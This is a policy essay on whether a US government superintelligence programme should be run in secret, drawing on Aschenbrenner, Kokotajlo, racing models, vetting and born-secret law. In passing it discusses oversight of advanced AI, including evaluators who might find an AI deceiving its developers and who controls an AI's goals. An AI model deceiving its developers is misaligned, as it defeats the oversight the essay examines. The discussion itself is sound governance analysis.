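In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that the American government would run some kind of project to build superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The leading companies would merge into the project more or less voluntarily, and might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He calls this a prediction rather than a recommendation, but spends most of the essay arguing that the alternatives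 are worse.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts for AI and data-centre companies and to give them priority for supplies. It didn't ask for secrecy, and seems to have used "Manhattan Project" to mean money and urgency.

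The Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime laboratories, uses the phrase in the same way. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November President Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission, which combines AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories to speed up scientific research. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), officials compare its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is much more open than the Manhattan Project was. In July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications, and universities lead 168 of them.

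### What exists at the end of 2026

There is no public evidence that the United States has a secret programme to build superintelligence. That doesn't prove much, since a company could probably hide one for several months. But the government's public steps in the autumn of 2026 were to leave the work with the companies and ask them to police themselves.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories left open whether Congress should later make these promises law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)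 reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

The "Super Intelligence Force" is a task force of officials and won't work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, though its name suggests a weapons project. The country's intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, runs it, AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, commissioned a study of AI's risks and discussed no new laws. One of its leaders is setting up a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. In November the Justice Department announced a separate task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI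 technology from misuse, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Some government work on AI is secret. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has a classified annex (Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). A classified annex is normal for a military plan and doesn't suggest a hidden laboratory.

The most interesting case so far concerns encryption. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, told the operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to stronger methods. An official wouldn't say which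 companies had found the weaknesses (Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

The NSA had reportedly gone further in private, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Cornelißen (2026) relays this New York Times report in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. The agency has also spent months using AI to test encryption standards, and keeps the results to itself. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, dates the request to some weeks before the public warning. The Times relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed the story.

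If it is true, the arrangement looks more like Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 than Los Alamos. Breit asked physicists to hold back papers on one dangerous subject, but they kept working for their universities.

Aschenbrenner's forecast still has time to come true. He expected people in Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, and that part is proving fairly accurate. He also expected their fear to lead to a government project, but so far it has led to auditors instead.

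### What would secrecy protect?

Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a private company probably can't protect its model weights if stealing them becomes the top priority of China's intelligence service. Protecting them would take vetted staff, constant monitoring, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. RAND's security levels broadly support him, since level 5, which is meant to stop such an operation, is almost certainly still out of reach. A theft would also make the developer's precautions fairly pointless, because the thief would decide how carefully to use the model.

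But this is an argument for keeping the content of the work secret. The government could guard the weights at a publicly known site, as it does with nuclear weapons. Hiding the site as well would give spies one more thing to find out, but it would rule out open recruitment, a public budget and most outside scrutiny. The benefit doesn't seem worth those losses, especially since a site that needs as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide.

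Secrecy might also give the leading developer time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wants that developer to be able to "spend some of our lead" on making its systems trustworthy. Competing companies find this hard because any company that slows down may lose customers to the others. A merged project would have no American competitor, and if spies couldn't steal its work, its foreign competitors would stay further behind.

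The people in charge would still have to choose to slow down. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and they tested their own bomb ten weeks later. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in the British Mission, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and an official who believes that will find it hard to order a long pause.

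Encryption provides a better argument for secrecy. If an AI system finds a flaw in an encryption method that banks and hospitals depend on, publishing the details would help thieves before anyone could replace it. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws already keep them quiet while the software's maker prepares a fix. This kind of secrecy covers a specific finding and ends once the flaw is fixed, so a few people could maintain it for several months without a secret programme.

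Even here, someone outside the NSA should monitor how long the flaws are kept secret. The NSA intercepts foreign messages as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a flaw that nobody repairs. The public warning also told any rival with a good AI model that there are weaknesses worth looking for.

### Who would check the programme?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to be tempted to tell only its own leaders and a few officials. A small group of safety researchers would then have to decide quickly whether to trust the system, and most of the world's experts couldn't help because they wouldn't know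 there was a problem. The few people who knew could also decide what goals the AI has and whom it obeys.

A secret programme would probably hire some of the best safety researchers, as its supporters could point out. But they would all have the same employer and the same deadline, and a researcher who thinks the whole approach is mistaken would be unlikely to get the job. Oak Ridge had plenty of capable engineers, but it was a visitor from another site who noticed that they might start a chain reaction.

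The government's existing checks aren't reassuring either. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the Commerce Department centre that tests new models. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings. Outsiders can debate this only because the centre used to publish and former officials can talk. In a classified programme the reports would never have been public, so outsiders wouldn't notice when they stopped.

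Aschenbrenner worries more about companies than about the state. He thinks superintelligence could let a chief executive overthrow the government, and he trusts the state more because laws, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. But the comparison with nuclear weapons supports his argument less than he thinks. Gibbons notes that an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this.

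Courts and legislators also can't restrain a programme they haven't heard of. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he says the government probably shouldn't keep Congress and the vice-president uninformed as it did during the war, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's most important officials. Confirmation hearings would reveal the project's existence.

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against a single project because they think it would concentrate power. While several companies have similar systems, each limits what the others can do with theirs. A merger would remove that limit, even if the government owned the result. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether a single project would be more secure or would calm the race with China.

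Secrecy can also lead the people who are in on the secret to make worse decisions. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw this lesson from the debates over the atomic bomb, when few officials knew enough to think about international control before they had to choose a policy. Truman had less than four months to consider it. A president who learned of a superintelligence project when it was nearly finished might have even less time, and would have to rely on advice from the people building it.

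### How might rivals respond?

China would have good reason to fear an American project whether it went well or badly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state rushing for superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to secretly degrade that state's training runs, hack its data centres or bomb them. This threat underlies "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and Hendrycks and colleagues think it already deters states from rushing for superintelligence.

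To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments say in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside. A secret programme conflicts with all of this except perhaps the remote location. The threat of sabotage couldn't restrain a programme that nobody had discovered, and if a rival did discover it, the secrecy would look like evidence of bad intentions.

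One weakness of this theory is that a rival has to know when a project has become dangerous. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, so a government might bomb one that was answering customers' questions or ignore one that was training a superintelligence. Openness would reduce this risk, but it has the same problem as Niels Bohr's wartime plan. A government that opens its data centres while its rival doesn't may only make sabotage easier.

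### Does a bigger lead make a race safer?

The case for secrecy relies on the idea that a developer with a large lead can be careful and still win. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (perfect safety). Its score is its ability minus its level of care, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winning team's level of care.

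Teams also differ in how much they would hate to see a rival win, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (*e*). A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. For a team with *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead in ability by *d*. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can overtake it by taking a little less care than *s* − *d*. A safe victory is worth 1 to the follower and a disaster is worth 0, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

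*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader can therefore set its level of care at *d*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller, without losing the race. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 80%. In this model, anything that narrows the lead, such as a stolen insight, makes the race more dangerous.

The model also suggests, oddly, that hiding progress might make a race a little safer. Suppose *e* is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both teams know both abilities, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. If neither team knows either ability, not even its own, each team's best choice is a care level of 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. The risk is higher with full information because a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to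 take less care to stay ahead. Real developers, though, know a good deal about their own ability and will guess at everyone else's.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argue that narrowing the leader's advantage can make a race safer, because the side that is behind may take large risks when it has little chance of winning otherwise.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. A country far behind has a 5% chance of winning if it is careful. It can raise that to 25% by cutting corners, but its AI would then have a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If it cares only about winning safely, cutting corners is worth

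0.25 × 0.6 = 15%

which is better than 5%, so it gambles. Now suppose the country is close behind, with a 45% chance if it is careful and 60% if it cuts corners. Gambling is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which is less than 45%, so it stays careful.

The two models differ mainly in whether the follower can still win. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with known abilities, the better team always wins, so only its care affects the outcome. If the follower has some chance of winning, its recklessness affects the outcome too. A successful secret programme could make America more careful and China less careful, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Neither model has been a guide to any real race yet, so they can't settle the matter, but they show that a larger lead isn't automatically safer for the world.

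### The price of vetting

Aschenbrenner expects "extreme vetting", constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and work in a sealed facility built for classified material. Deciding who may enter would probably be the hardest part. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and a large share of the country's AI researchers grew up elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Many of those people have since become citizens, but investigators would still have to look into their families and contacts abroad.

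A citizens-only rule in 1942 would have excluded Enrico Fermi, one of the project's best physicists, who built the first reactor that December and didn't become an American citizen until 1944. It would also have excluded Klaus Fuchs, but not the other three known spies at Los Alamos, who were born in the United States.

A full investigation for a top-secret clearance can also take many months, which is hard to reconcile with a race in which the leader may be only a few months ahead. Groves got around this problem by letting people start work while the checks continued, or by overruling the security staff, as he did for Oppenheimer. Those running an AI programme would be tempted to do the same, and the programme would then bear much of the burden of vetting without getting all of the protection.

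Researchers could also refuse to join. A young physicist who turned down the Manhattan Project might have been drafted, whereas an AI researcher can take a well-paid job at a company or go abroad. If the government closed the companies' laboratories to stop researchers working there, it would encourage them to leave the country. Foreign researchers who went home would take their judgement with them, as Qian Xuesen did. Vannevar Bush thought during the war that a scientist the government had doubts about was safer inside the project under oath than outside it and speculating. That still makes some sense, but only for people the programme is willing to trust with some of its secrets.

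### Born secret

Guarding the programme's own staff wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere from having the same ideas. Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it revised in 1954. The act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it counts as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen classified material.

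Ordinary classification is narrower than a born-secret law. It covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produces for it. A national AI programme could therefore classify its own results under existing rules, and could bring in a company's research by contract. It would need a born-secret law only to silence people outside the programme.

Such a law would run into the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The main test of the nuclear rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources and interviews.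 A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

A ban on AI ideas would be harder to defend. The judge in 1979 could point to a single weapon that might kill millions, while a method for training models is largely mathematics and may be equally useful for translating novels and designing weapons. Congress would have to describe the forbidden ideas clearly enough for researchers to recognise them, without revealing which ones are most useful. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but it is unclear whether they would treat model weights the same way. If the government took over a company's weights or trade secrets, it would probably have to pay for them, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when it takes private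 property.

Congress could try a narrow law covering, for example, the weights of models above a certain capability. Such a law would have a better chance in court, since weights are more like a dangerous product than an opinion. It would do little to keep algorithmic insights secret, which leak most easily.

### Keeping only part of it secret

A government doesn't have to choose between Los Alamos and publishing everything. The table compares three intermediate designs, which it could combine.

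| Design | What stays secret | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weights, published safety findings | The weights and the details of training | Test results, serious incidents and the rules the AI should follow | Outsiders can't check the findings |
| Cleared outside evaluators | The same, plus most details of the tests | A short verdict | The programme may choose its own evaluators |
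| Safeguards in the law that creates the programme | Technical work | That it exists, who runs it and when it must stop | Officials may waive the rules in an emergency |

Publishing safety findings would answer part of Kokotajlo's objection, because outside experts could at least look for mistakes in the reasoning. Some findings would also help competitors build better models, so somebody would have to decide what to publish, as Henry Smyth did in 1945. But other scientists could test the physics Smyth described, whereas outside experts couldn't repeat an experiment on a model they weren't allowed to use.

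Evaluators with clearances could repeat it if they had access to the model itself, enough compute to test the model properly, and permission to report bad news to someone other than the programme's director. The last condition is the difficult one, because an evaluator who discovers that the AI has been deceiving its developers can't tell a newspaper, and the programme could withdraw his clearance in response to an unwelcome report. Congress could reduce this danger by choosing some of the evaluators itself and giving them a right to brief its committees. The external auditors promised in the White House accord are a weaker safeguard because each company hires its own.

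Safeguards also work better if the government adopts them before the project starts, when nobody yet knows whom they will inconvenience. A founding law could require Senate confirmation, as Aschenbrenner suggests, and set tests that a model must pass before the next training run. It could also require two separate offices to agree before anyone changes the AI's goals or gives it control of weapons. Officials would be tempted to ignore these rules if they received an intelligence report that China was about to win. The rules would have more force if evaluators outside the chain of command could check whether they were being followed.

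Kokotajlo and his colleagues would go much further towards openness. In their AI 2040 scenario, *Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This would remove most of the reasons for spying, but it would also make dangerous methods available to anyone with enough chips, so the plan depends on its data-centre inspections working for over a decade. Without those inspections, the best available option looks like guarding the weights, publishing findings and using independent evaluators, which gives most of the protection Aschenbrenner wants and leaves outsiders able to object.

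Any secrecy should also have an end date. Alex Wellerstein warns in *Restricted Data* that secrecy is much easier to start than to stop. Congress made a version of the emergency wartime rules permanent in 1946, and the offices, careers and habits they created outlasted the war. The Manhattan Project's own account of its security stayed classified until 2014. Reviewing old documents is slow, and officials may get into trouble for releasing the wrong page but almost never for withholding a harmless one. A law could instead make an AI programme's secrets expire after a few years unless somebody justified keeping each one.
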